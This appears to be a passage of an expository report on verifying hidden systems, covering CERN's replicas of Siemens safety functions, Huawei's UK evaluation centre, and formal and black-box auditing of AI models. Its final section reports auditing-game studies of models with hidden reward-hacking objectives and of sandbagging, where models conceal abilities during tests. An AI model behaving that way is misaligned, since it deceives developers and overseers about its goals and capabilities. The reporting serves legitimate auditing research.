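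Dana Angluin showed in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) that the task becomes manageable if two kinds of question can be answered. The first is how the machine responds to a particular input sequence, which anyone with black-box access can find out. Angluin's algorithm uses the answers to determine which sequences must lead to different states. In the simplified FDBACK, for example, ERROR is 0 after one cycle of deviation and also after two. A further cycle of deviation raises an error after two cycles but not after one, so the machine must have been in two different states.

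Once the algorithm has a complete hypothesis about the machine, it uses the second kind of question, an equivalence query, to check whether the hypothesis is correct. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the machine differ. The algorithm uses each counterexample to find at least one state it had missed, so a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* equivalence queries. The number of ordinary tests grows only polynomially in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample.

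Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that their process can be considered automata learning. Their engineers wrote the replica directly as PLC code because no tool could generate such code from a learned automaton. They could use the simulator to find the function's output for a given input sequence, but had no one to tell them whether the replica matched the original. Siemens could have checked this by using a model checker to compare its source code with CERN's replica. It could then have answered "yes" or supplied one sequence on which the two differed, and either answer would have disclosed almost nothing about the code.

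Angluin proposed random testing for cases where no one can say whether a replica matches the original. Suppose the two agree on about 4,600 randomly chosen sequences. If they disagreed on at least one sequence in a thousand, the test would have had at least a 99 per cent chance of showing it. A few dozen random sequences of 25 cycles would almost certainly expose the difference over ACK, since ACK would often be 1 for two cycles in succession. Once the simulation was automated, random tests would be easy to add to CERN's hand-picked scenarios. But they would almost certainly miss a deviation that only one particular sequence of 25 cycles can trigger.

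Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis combined learning with model checking in *Black Box Checking* (1999). Their model checker looks for a violation of the requirement in the current hypothesis about the hidden machine. If it finds one, the tester tries the same inputs on the real machine. If the machine also violates the requirement, the fault is real; otherwise, the hypothesis was wrong and the algorithm corrects it. The tester has to compare the whole hypothesis with the machine only when the model checker finds no more violations. Engineers can likewise confirm a fault reported by PLCverif by replaying its counterexample on a controller with the original functions in place, but a finding that there are no faults depends on the replica.

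### When a finite set of tests is enough

M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978) found conditions under which tests alone can prove that a hidden machine matches a model. The tester must know an upper limit on the number of states in the machine and be able to reset it, and the machine must respond the same way every time.

Each test has three parts. The first brings the model to one of its states. The second applies a sequence of inputs, and the complete set of tests includes every possible sequence of up to *h* + 1 cycles, where *h* is the maximum number of extra states the hidden machine may have compared with the model. The third applies inputs that identify the state the machine has reached.

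The simplified replica of FDBACK has four states: no deviation, one cycle of deviation, two cycles of deviation, and error. The tester can reach them by keeping ON at 1 for zero, one, two or three cycles, with FEEDBACK at 1 and ACK at 0. Two short sequences are enough to tell the four states apart. One consists of two more cycles with ON = 1, and the other is a single cycle with ON = 0. Three on/off inputs have eight combinations per cycle, so the number of tests is at most

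4 × 2 × (1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8ʰ⁺¹).

| Extra states (*h*) | Maximum number of tests | Longest test | Running time at 200 ms per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 6 cycles | under 2 minutes |
| 1 | 584 | 7 cycles | about 14 minutes |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 11 cycles | about 2 months |
| 10 | 79 billion | 16 cycles | about 8,000 years |

A version that clears errors only on a rising edge of ACK has exactly one more state than the replica, because after an error it has to remember whether ACK was 1 in the previous cycle. It would pass all 72 tests in the first row, because none of them keeps ACK at 1 for two consecutive cycles. The 584 tests in the second row would expose it, because one of them deviates for three cycles and keeps ACK at 1 in the third and fourth. The replica then clears the error, but the rising-edge version does not.

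For the simplified function, a quarter of an hour of testing could prove equivalence if somebody could guarantee that the hidden function had no more than five states. Black-box tests cannot supply this guarantee, for the reason Moore gave. The amount of memory a function uses sets a limit, but usually one too high to be useful, since four bytes are enough for more than four billion states. A useful limit would have to come from someone who had seen the code. The original FDBACK would also need many more tests than the simplified version. Its five on/off inputs have 32 combinations, so each additional hidden state would multiply the number of tests by about 32 instead of 8.

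### Who has examined Siemens's code

Siemens states that it created and tested the library functions and that TÜV certified them. Several German inspection companies, including TÜV SÜD, use the name TÜV. TÜV SÜD's *Report to the Certificate M6A 067803 0019 Rev. 00* (2019) covers Siemens's whole safety system, including the function library. Siemens commissioned the assessment, which included software analysis, fault simulations, software tests and functional tests. TÜV SÜD found the system suitable for uses up to SIL 3, the second highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508.

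TÜV SÜD's *Annex 1 of the Report to the Certificate Z10 067803 0020* (2020) lists the certified functions by name and version, including the emergency stop, the counter and version 1.5 of FDBACK. Version 1.5 was still the newest in the German edition of Siemens' manual *SIMATIC Safety* (2023), so CERN probably modelled that version. Siemens also states that versions 1.1 to 1.5 have the same functions as version 1.0, so a replica of such a stable component can remain valid for years.

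TÜV SÜD does not specify in its list of tests whether its assessors read FDBACK's source code. An analysis of software for SIL 3 would normally involve reading it, so they probably did. The details belong in separate technical reports, which TÜV SÜD identifies by number but does not have to publish.

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, does not require users of pre-existing software to see its code. It accepts such software in a safety function if the supplier developed it in compliance with the standard, if earlier use has shown it to be reliable, or if an assessment shows that it is good enough despite having been developed another way. In every case, the software must also have a safety manual that describes it precisely and completely enough for others to assess the safety functions that rely on it.

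FDBACK fits the first description because TÜV SÜD reports that Siemens developed and tested the elements of the system according to the relevant standards. TÜV SÜD also counts *SIMATIC Safety* among the system's safety manuals, and its assessment covered the safety information in the product documentation. CERN therefore built its replica from a document that was part of the certification. This makes a serious discrepancy between the manual and the code less likely, though a correct manual can still leave out a detail that a proof needs.

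Siemens has a related procedure for safety functions that its customers or other companies write and protect. The summary that engineers use to accept a plant does not include the source code of these functions. Siemens requires the author of a protected function to carry out its acceptance in advance and to supply its signature, a short code that identifies its exact content. The people who accept the finished plant then check that the signature of the installed function matches the author's. This confirms that the installed code is the code its author accepted, but they do not judge the hidden code themselves.

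TÜV SÜD prints the signatures of the library functions for older controllers in its annex. The signature for recent versions of FDBACK is 8395. A signature of four hexadecimal digits has only 65,536 possible values, so checking it can catch the accidental installation of a wrong version but offers little protection against deliberate forgery.

TÜV SÜD certified Siemens's original functions, and its certificate does not extend to CERN's replicas or GSI's program. TÜV SÜD leaves responsibility for a programmed safety function with the application's developer and requires complete functional testing before acceptance. When run on a real controller, these tests use the original FDBACK, so they could reveal an error that the model checker missed because a replica was faulty. They would still cover only a small part of the possible configurations.

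### Relying less on the replica

A verifier can also prove some requirements without an accurate replica. The most cautious method lets the hidden function return any output in any cycle. If the model checker still finds no violation, the requirement holds whatever Siemens's code does. Suppose the requirement is that the program never permits the beam while a door is open. If the program checks the doors separately from ERROR, the requirement would hold even if FDBACK returned the wrong output.

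The method fails for a requirement such as "the beam goes off within one second if a magnet does not respond", because a function that can return anything may never report the fault. The verifier must then add assumptions, for instance that ERROR becomes 1 within the set time plus a stated tolerance, and that it remains 1 until ACK rises. These assumptions come from the manual, and CERN could test each one separately or ask Siemens or TÜV SÜD to confirm it. An exact replica requires the verifier to assume every detail of the function's behaviour, including details that no requirement depends on.

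The fewer assumptions the verifier makes, the more false alarms the model checker produces, and someone has to investigate each one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention that PLCverif can work with such assumptions and discuss them for values passed between modules of a program, but for the Siemens functions they describe only replicas. They also do not report how many of GSI's requirements depended on FDBACK, so readers cannot tell how much of the proof would still hold if the replica of FDBACK contained an error.

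### The replicas are public

CERN publishes its replicas as part of PLCverif. Besides FDBACK, the emergency stop and the counter, the 2023 list by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues includes passivation and reintegration. In these, the controller substitutes safe values for those of a faulty input or output module and later brings the module back into use. Other engineers who verify Siemens programs with PLCverif can use the replicas instead of building their own, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call intricate and labour-intensive work.

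If a replica contains an error, projects that use it will inherit the error. But anyone who has Siemens's software can run the replica alongside the original and report any difference. Publishing the replicas therefore gives CERN a partial substitute for the equivalence query that only Siemens could answer in full. Users may try inputs that CERN did not, but this helps only if they compare the replica with the original instead of trusting it.

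Siemens probably loses little from CERN's public replica of its safety functions. The Siemens manual already describes what the functions do, and a customer who needs a certified safety system cannot use CERN's code in place of the certified library. An AI developer would have more to lose from a public replica of its model, because the model's behaviour is most of what the developer sells.

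## Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

CERN never saw the code of the Siemens functions in GSI's program. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, did let security engineers in Britain read its source code, under strict secrecy, at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. For years, however, the engineers could not show that British networks were running the code they had read.

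Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it later supplied Vodafone, EE, O2 and others. The government wanted assurance that so much equipment from a Chinese company did not endanger national security. Someone who can exploit a flaw in such equipment may be able to read customers' traffic or shut down part of a network. In 2010, Huawei and the government agreed on a set of safeguards. The centre, one of the most important of these, opened that November. The centre's supervisors give this account in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*.

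### Huawei's building, the government's vetting

Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs. But the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and later to GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. GCHQ and Huawei jointly chose the candidates to succeed him, a GCHQ director chaired the interviews, and Huawei ratified the appointment of David Pollington from Microsoft.

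Every member of staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain's intelligence officers hold. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, typically after six months. The Board's *Annual Report 2016* reports that the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers between April and December 2015. Nine people accepted, and one of them withdrew before starting. Four recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and 2018 and had to leave. The team grew from about 30 people in early 2016 to 39 at the end of 2019.

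Government security teams approved the building for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all the company's source code. Staff could do their core work only there, which is one reason the pandemic cut product evaluations from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

The engineers had white-box access. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks. In a product evaluation, the engineers examined one piece of equipment by itself, mostly with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they built a copy of part of an operator's network, where possible with the operator's real settings, and searched it for weaknesses as an attacker would.

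### The Oversight Board

In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for an urgent review of the centre and a stronger role for GCHQ. The National Security Adviser carried out the review, and the government published a summary as *Huawei cyber security review* (2013). He found the centre effective and independent enough, but recommended a board to supervise it.

The Oversight Board first met in 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, and Ryan Ding, a Huawei executive, was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei and the centre itself. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

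GCHQ, and later the NCSC, approved the centre's programme each year and reviewed its technical competence. The accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the government paid for this audit. The auditors examined budgets, recruitment, planning and reporting, but not the quality of the technical work.

The terms of reference, reprinted in the Board's *Annual Report 2018*, forbade members to disclose information without its owner's written consent, but this did not override the Board's duty to report to the National Security Adviser. Huawei could argue that a matter was commercially sensitive, and the Board would take this into account as long as it could still report properly on risks to Britain, so Huawei could not insist on redactions. The Board stated in each of its reports for 2015, 2016 and 2018 to 2021 that it had needed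 no confidential annex.

The network operators also had secrets. A list of the products an operator wanted evaluated would reveal its plans for new services, so the Board did not normally see the full evaluation programme.

From 2012, the centre sent each finding to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a vulnerability was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might receive the details later so that the operators could protect themselves first, as happened in 2019. That year, the auditors also found that three reports on low-impact issues had reached Huawei before anyone else, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat.

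### Binary equivalence

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The complete process, called a build, also adds components from other suppliers and applies settings that determine which parts of the source to include.

Suppose the source code for a base station accepts only a password chosen by the network operator. Someone at the factory adds a line that also accepts a second, fixed password, builds the binary from the altered source and sends the unaltered source to Banbury. The reviewers could read every line of the source they received without finding the second password. They would have a similar problem if the factory sent an old version or left out some files by mistake.

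To rule this out, a verifier has to connect the source to the equipment:

1. The supplier delivers the complete source code and the build environment, meaning the compiler, the other tools and their settings.
2. The verifier builds a binary from them.
3. The verifier compares this binary with the one the supplier released to customers.
4. The verifier or the operator confirms that the equipment in the network runs the released binary.

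In the example, the extra line would show up as a difference in the third step. But harmless differences can appear there too, for instance when a compiler writes the time of the build into the binary. The centre therefore looked for binary equivalence, which allows the two binaries to differ as long as someone can explain the differences.

This works only if a build is repeatable. In the *Annual Report 2019*, the Board described Huawei build machines that held leftovers from earlier builds, and tools that could produce different binaries from the same source. If two legitimate builds differ in thousands of places, a reviewer is unlikely to notice one more difference caused by a hidden password.

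The verifier also cannot judge the quality of the code from equivalence, because a perfect rebuild will contain any dangerous bug that is in the source.

The centre first tried to demonstrate equivalence in 2011 and failed. The Board explained in its *Annual Report 2020* that Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide full code and build environments, and it delivered the code again during 2017, with every new package larger than the one it replaced.

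### What the Board reported

| Report | Link between source code and equipment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Early work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | Incomplete source code, builds not repeatable | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One product rebuilt successfully | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Checks on further products unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance |
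| 2021 | Eight builds met the requirement during 2020 | No overall improvement in quality |

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the Board considered the risks sufficiently mitigated. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what it had learned, which was that the centre had received incomplete code and could not reproduce Huawei's builds. A year later the Board lowered its assessment, although one product had been rebuilt and the missing code delivered. By then it also knew that Huawei's products used another company's operating system, whose regular support would end in 2020, before many of the products were due to retire.

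In 2018, the Board wrote that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. From 2019, it said the same about whether the risks could be mitigated in the long term. It added that this was not a judgement on how secure British networks were at the time. Operators had other defences, and the people who had to manage the defects knew them well because of the centre's work.

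In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. It reported significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and to some especially badly written components, rather than to a further decline in Huawei's products. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether the equipment was becoming safer.

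The centre's comparison of two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station is more informative. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases, and 304 partial copies. Whenever someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and correct every affected copy. The newer version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

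The centre also found code that looked safer than it was. The common instruction *memcpy* copies data from one part of memory to another without checking whether it fits. If a program copies a 20-byte message into a 16-byte space, the last four bytes overwrite whatever is stored next, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. A safe version of the instruction also takes the size of the destination and does not copy more than fits.

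Huawei's rules required the safe version of *memcpy*, which checks that the data will fit in the destination. In some places, programmers had written an instruction with "safe" in its name, but a definition elsewhere made the compiler discard the destination size and use ordinary *memcpy*. In others, they called the safe version but gave it the size of the message as the size of the destination, so the check could never fail. Someone who searched the source for forbidden instructions could easily have missed both practices. The centre examined the binary of one circuit board that handled outside traffic and found that about 11 per cent of the direct calls to *memcpy*-like functions went to unsafe versions. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

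In 2019, the centre discovered critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line access equipment, and operators had to take what the Board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities, but its fix added a command that could switch off other protections. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain. By the time of the *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei had fixed everything the centre reported in 2020, although the Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software.

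### Huawei's response

In 2016, the centre reported many of the faults in Huawei's build process, but Huawei rejected the report. Two years later, the company accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The Board called the $2 billion no more than an initial budget for unspecified activities, and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

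Huawei (2019) publicly presented the 2019 report as a vindication. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report showed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (secret means of access) and that its "front doors are always open". The second claim is largely fair, because few suppliers have let a foreign government's experts examine so much of their code.

The first claim goes further than the evidence. The NCSC had said it did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, but that judgement was about the flaws the centre had found. The same report warned that nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury was the code used to build the software in British networks. Reading that source could not rule out a backdoor added during the build.

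### Should the supplier pay for its own examination?

The National Security Adviser supported keeping the centre inside Huawei mainly because he concluded that this was the best way to ensure complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. A company is probably more willing to hand its source code to its own employees in a building it has approved than to a foreign intelligence agency. The arrangement also made Huawei pay for the extra scrutiny.

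Huawei owned and funded the centre, which still reported hundreds of flaws in Huawei's products. The Board, including its Huawei members, unanimously approved reports that damaged the company's reputation. Ernst & Young found no major concerns about the centre's independence in any of the published audits.

But the centre lacked the financial independence that NASA and the National Academies ask for, because it had to agree its budget with Huawei. Its managing director could spend the money freely under a letter of authority from the company, but that letter expired in December 2020 and Huawei replaced it late. Huawei also missed the deadline for 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests in 2019, and one delay held up a review. In 2020, an unspecified contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The Board found no lasting harm to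 the centre's work, but each of these problems arose because the centre depended on the company it was examining.

Being part of Huawei's British subsidiary also left the centre exposed to American sanctions. In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it. It soon added the subsidiary, and the centre had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Ltd, which was not on the list but still belonged indirectly to Huawei.

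Besides the question of independence from Huawei, there was a problem with oversight, because GCHQ directed the centre's work, assessed its competence and chaired the Board that judged whether the scheme was succeeding. The NCSC described the discovery of serious defects as a sign that the model was working properly. That is reasonable, but if finding no defects would also have counted as success, it is hard to see what would have counted as failure. A reviewer with no stake in the scheme might have asked sooner why the 2011 attempt at equivalence had failed.

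### Britain's decision on Huawei equipment

The Board's criticisms did not by themselves lead Britain to exclude Huawei. In January 2020, after the Board had given limited assurance in two reports, the government still allowed operators to use the company's equipment under restrictions. One condition was that the centre continue its work.

In May 2020, the United States tightened its controls on products made abroad with American technology. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more effort and skill to examine the new hardware. The NCSC now feared that it and the centre could not provide enough assurance for some future products. On 14 July, the government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year (reported by IT World Canada) and ordered the removal of existing equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The Board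 had no part in the decision, but the official reason was that Britain expected to lose the ability to verify the equipment it was buying.

The centre was still operating when the Board reported in June 2021. Huawei had agreed to keep the existing arrangement for that year, and the NCSC considered the centre essential as long as British networks contained Huawei equipment. But the Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products, and Parliament was considering a bill that would give the government new powers over suppliers' equipment.

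By the end of 2018, the centre had been reading Huawei's source code for eight years but had not shown, for any product in a British network, that the code it had read was the code in use. It could rebuild only one product, in a version that no operator had been able to install. Siemens's customers, by contrast, cannot read FDBACK but can check the signature of the installed version. A verifier needs both to read the code and to confirm that it is the code installed. Likewise, an auditor who examines an AI model's weights must also establish that the public is using that model. Even then, the result applies only to the version examined. In 2019, Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

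## What testers of AI models find with and without the internals

CERN proved requirements about the code it could read and built replicas of functions whose code it could not read. The equivalents for a large AI model would be proving properties from its weights, if the developer grants access to them, and otherwise learning a replica from its answers. Neither method works yet for anything close to a frontier model, so auditors rely on experiments. Several studies have compared what auditors find with different kinds of access.

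### Proof from the weights

To verify a neural network formally, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and a program tries to prove that the outputs meet the requirement for every input in the set. Researchers most often study local robustness, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. The network is locally robust for that photograph if the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than a small amount, ε.

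The usual method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Since *z* equals 2*x*₁, it always lies between −2 and 2. A program that handles one layer at a time calculates that *y*₁ and *y*₂ each lie between −2 and 2, but it doesn't record that they depend on the same inputs, so it gives *z* a range of −4 to 4. It could not prove that *z* never exceeds 3, even though this is true. Better programs track how each value depends on the original inputs, but they still have to approximate.

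When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the program splits the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0, so the program can check the two possibilities separately. With *n* undecided neurons, it may have to check 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

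Researchers meet every year to compare their programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Some of its results were:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
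| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifier of small images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the most similar to GSI's door program. They take five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and advise a pilot whether to turn, so engineers can write requirements about physical quantities. Each network has 300 neurons, so a proof may have to cover up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, and early attempts at some of the proofs took days or never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

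VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. It was also the largest a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16. Some of the competition's 18 requirements allow a change to one pixel, and others allow a change to the whole image.

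A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. Language models are transformers, which can draw on every earlier word when processing each word, and these are harder to verify than simple image classifiers. For this reason, the vision-transformer benchmark uses two unusually shallow and narrow networks, which label only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Another benchmark includes transformers among networks of up to 68 million parameters, but those take only five numbers as input.

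In the competition's language benchmark, verifiers have to leave out the largest part of the system. The benchmark has two classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A much larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verification programs check only the small network that reads them. They check whether the label stays the same throughout a box of values that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The best programs found violations in 662 of 1,080 cases, but a violating point may not correspond to any sentence that a person could type.

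*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to certify that the model's choice of next token, a word or piece of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. It multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 allowed some false certificates, while a factor of 2 allowed none in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The larger factor also reduced the share of cases the method could certify, from 54 to 40 per cent for changes within a radius of 0.002. Because the factor is based on trials, the certificates are weaker evidence than CERN's proofs.

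Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then perform worse. One image classifier trained this way for the 2026 competition labelled 57 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for only 35 per cent. More hardware helps with some problems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics processors, which cut the memory each needed from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks the same technique gave much wider ranges, so it could prove less.

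The verification programs can be wrong too. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner, but it came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The organisers can expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so it is unclear whether ACT did better than its rivals or made mistakes that nobody caught. The organisers hope to eventually require programs to output proofs that others can check.

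The tools may improve quickly. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 97 per cent of the winner's score. But even a perfect tool would need a formal requirement to check, and nobody has one for refusing to help with a weapon. A proof that GPT-2's next token stays the same under a tiny disturbance covers only one prompt and inputs very close to it.

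### A replica learned from the outputs

Tests can prove that a replica is exact only if someone can state the maximum number of hidden states, as Siemens could have done for FDBACK. An AI developer can't give a useful maximum, because nobody designed the model's states. A transformer can draw on every token it has read, so two prompts that differ in one early token may produce different answers much later, and the only obvious maximum is the number of possible texts.

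This number is enormous even for short prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257ⁿ possible prompts of *n* tokens:

| Tokens in the prompt | Possible prompts | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 35 hours |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200 years |
| 10 | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰ years |

Ten tokens make seven or eight English words. Most of the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings are nonsense, but a tester cannot ignore them, because nonsense sometimes defeats a model's safeguards.

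Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, a verifier with black-box access has to try every input before it can justifiably say that a requirement always holds. As in Moore's theorem about hidden machines, the reason is that a model could behave well on every prompt except the last one.

They also propose a replica that a verifier could analyse, in the form of a weighted automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of states in which each step carries a number, such as a probability. Computer scientists know how to compare such machines and check their properties, which they cannot do for a language model. Agarwal and colleagues show how to approximate a transformer by a weighted automaton, but only a transformer with a single layer, whereas GPT-2 has 12.

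Their procedure also requires a very large number of outputs. It fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. If the beginnings and endings have at most two tokens each, the table covers every text of up to four tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that means about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ outputs, which would take 200 years at the rate above.

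A second part of their work tests whether a model's outputs have nearly the same probabilities as those of an automaton. This suits language models, which choose their words partly at random, but it can miss rare dangerous outputs. The test adds up the differences in probability over all texts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 outputs where the automaton gives a harmless one, the total difference is 0.0002, and a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the two as equivalent.

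AI companies already make another kind of replica through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another until their answers are similar. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms when the aim is to build a competing model. An auditor would have a different aim, but the distilled model would be valuable to a competitor if it leaked.

Even with permission to distil a frontier model, an auditor could not use the result as CERN used its replicas, which were short enough for PLCverif to search exhaustively. A distilled model good enough to stand in for the original would itself be a large neural network, and just as hard to verify. It would also learn mostly from ordinary answers, so it might lack the rare behaviour that an auditor most needs to find.

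### Searching for faults

Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in 2024, before most of the relevant experiments were done. They argued that black-box tests are unreliable for finding faults that ordinary test questions miss, such as a backdoor that only an unusual input triggers. A black-box tester also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. If a dangerous question is refused, the model may be safe, or a filter may have blocked the model's answer. The tester cannot rely on the model's explanation either, because it often differs from the process that produced the answer.

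Two programs in the 2026 verification competition search for violations in very different ways, which allows a small comparison. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, tries inputs spread evenly over the permitted range and then searches around the most promising ones. SuperSimple reads the weights and follows gradients towards inputs that might break the requirement. Both ran on the same type of machine.

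| Benchmark | Inputs | Violations the winner found | SobolBox (black-box) | SuperSimple (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 |
| Logic puzzles coded as networks | 2 to 100 | 50 | 49 | 34 |

With five inputs, the black-box program did slightly better than the one that used gradients. With 30, the black-box program missed more than two-thirds of the violations, while the gradient program missed none. The puzzles have on/off answers, which SobolBox has a special method for searching. Gradients probably help less when the inputs cannot change gradually. The programs differ in more than their access, so the table is only suggestive, but it does show that access to the weights is no advantage without a suitable method. A prompt to a language model has far more possible values than any of these inputs, which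 favours the tester with gradients, although tokens cannot change gradually either.

Another benchmark contains networks with violations that the designers deliberately hid from gradient searches. SuperSimple found none of them and α,β-CROWN found 45. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, found seven. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, found 13 and gave eight wrong answers. All four programs had the complete weights.

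A strength of black-box testing is that a demonstrated failure is real no matter how it was found. The competition's rules illustrate this. If one program reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers run the network on the second program's input, and if the output breaks the requirement, the violation is real. Likewise, if a tester gets a language model to write a working cyberattack, the model can write one, and no later inspection of the weights will change that. Anyone with the same access can repeat the test.

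Finding no violation does not prove that none exists. SobolBox's designer calls its reports of no violation high-confidence but unsound, meaning that they can be false. On a set of image generators, two of its 21 answers were wrong. A developer that wants to say a model *cannot* help with an attack needs another kind of evidence, and the model's internals are a natural place to look for it.

### Auditing games

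Researchers can measure how well auditors do only with models whose secrets the researchers already know. In an auditing game, one team prepares such models, and another investigates them without knowing the secrets.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described a game at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with a model. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and it exploited their known mistakes even when this made its answers worse for the user. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the objective. They searched the training data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components people can try to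 interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not discover the objective.

This result favours deeper access, but it does not show which part of the access mattered, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. One team is also a very small sample, and the successful teams used some methods that need only a conversation with the model.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies sandbagging, where a model conceals its abilities during tests. If a model hides a dangerous skill, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. A team of three or four auditors received five models and their scores on tests of reasoning, science, programming, hacking and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models were hiding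 abilities.

The auditors had the weights throughout. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations, but they could not train the models or use gradients. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few worked examples. They gave these probabilities that each model was hiding something:

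| Model | Hiding abilities? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

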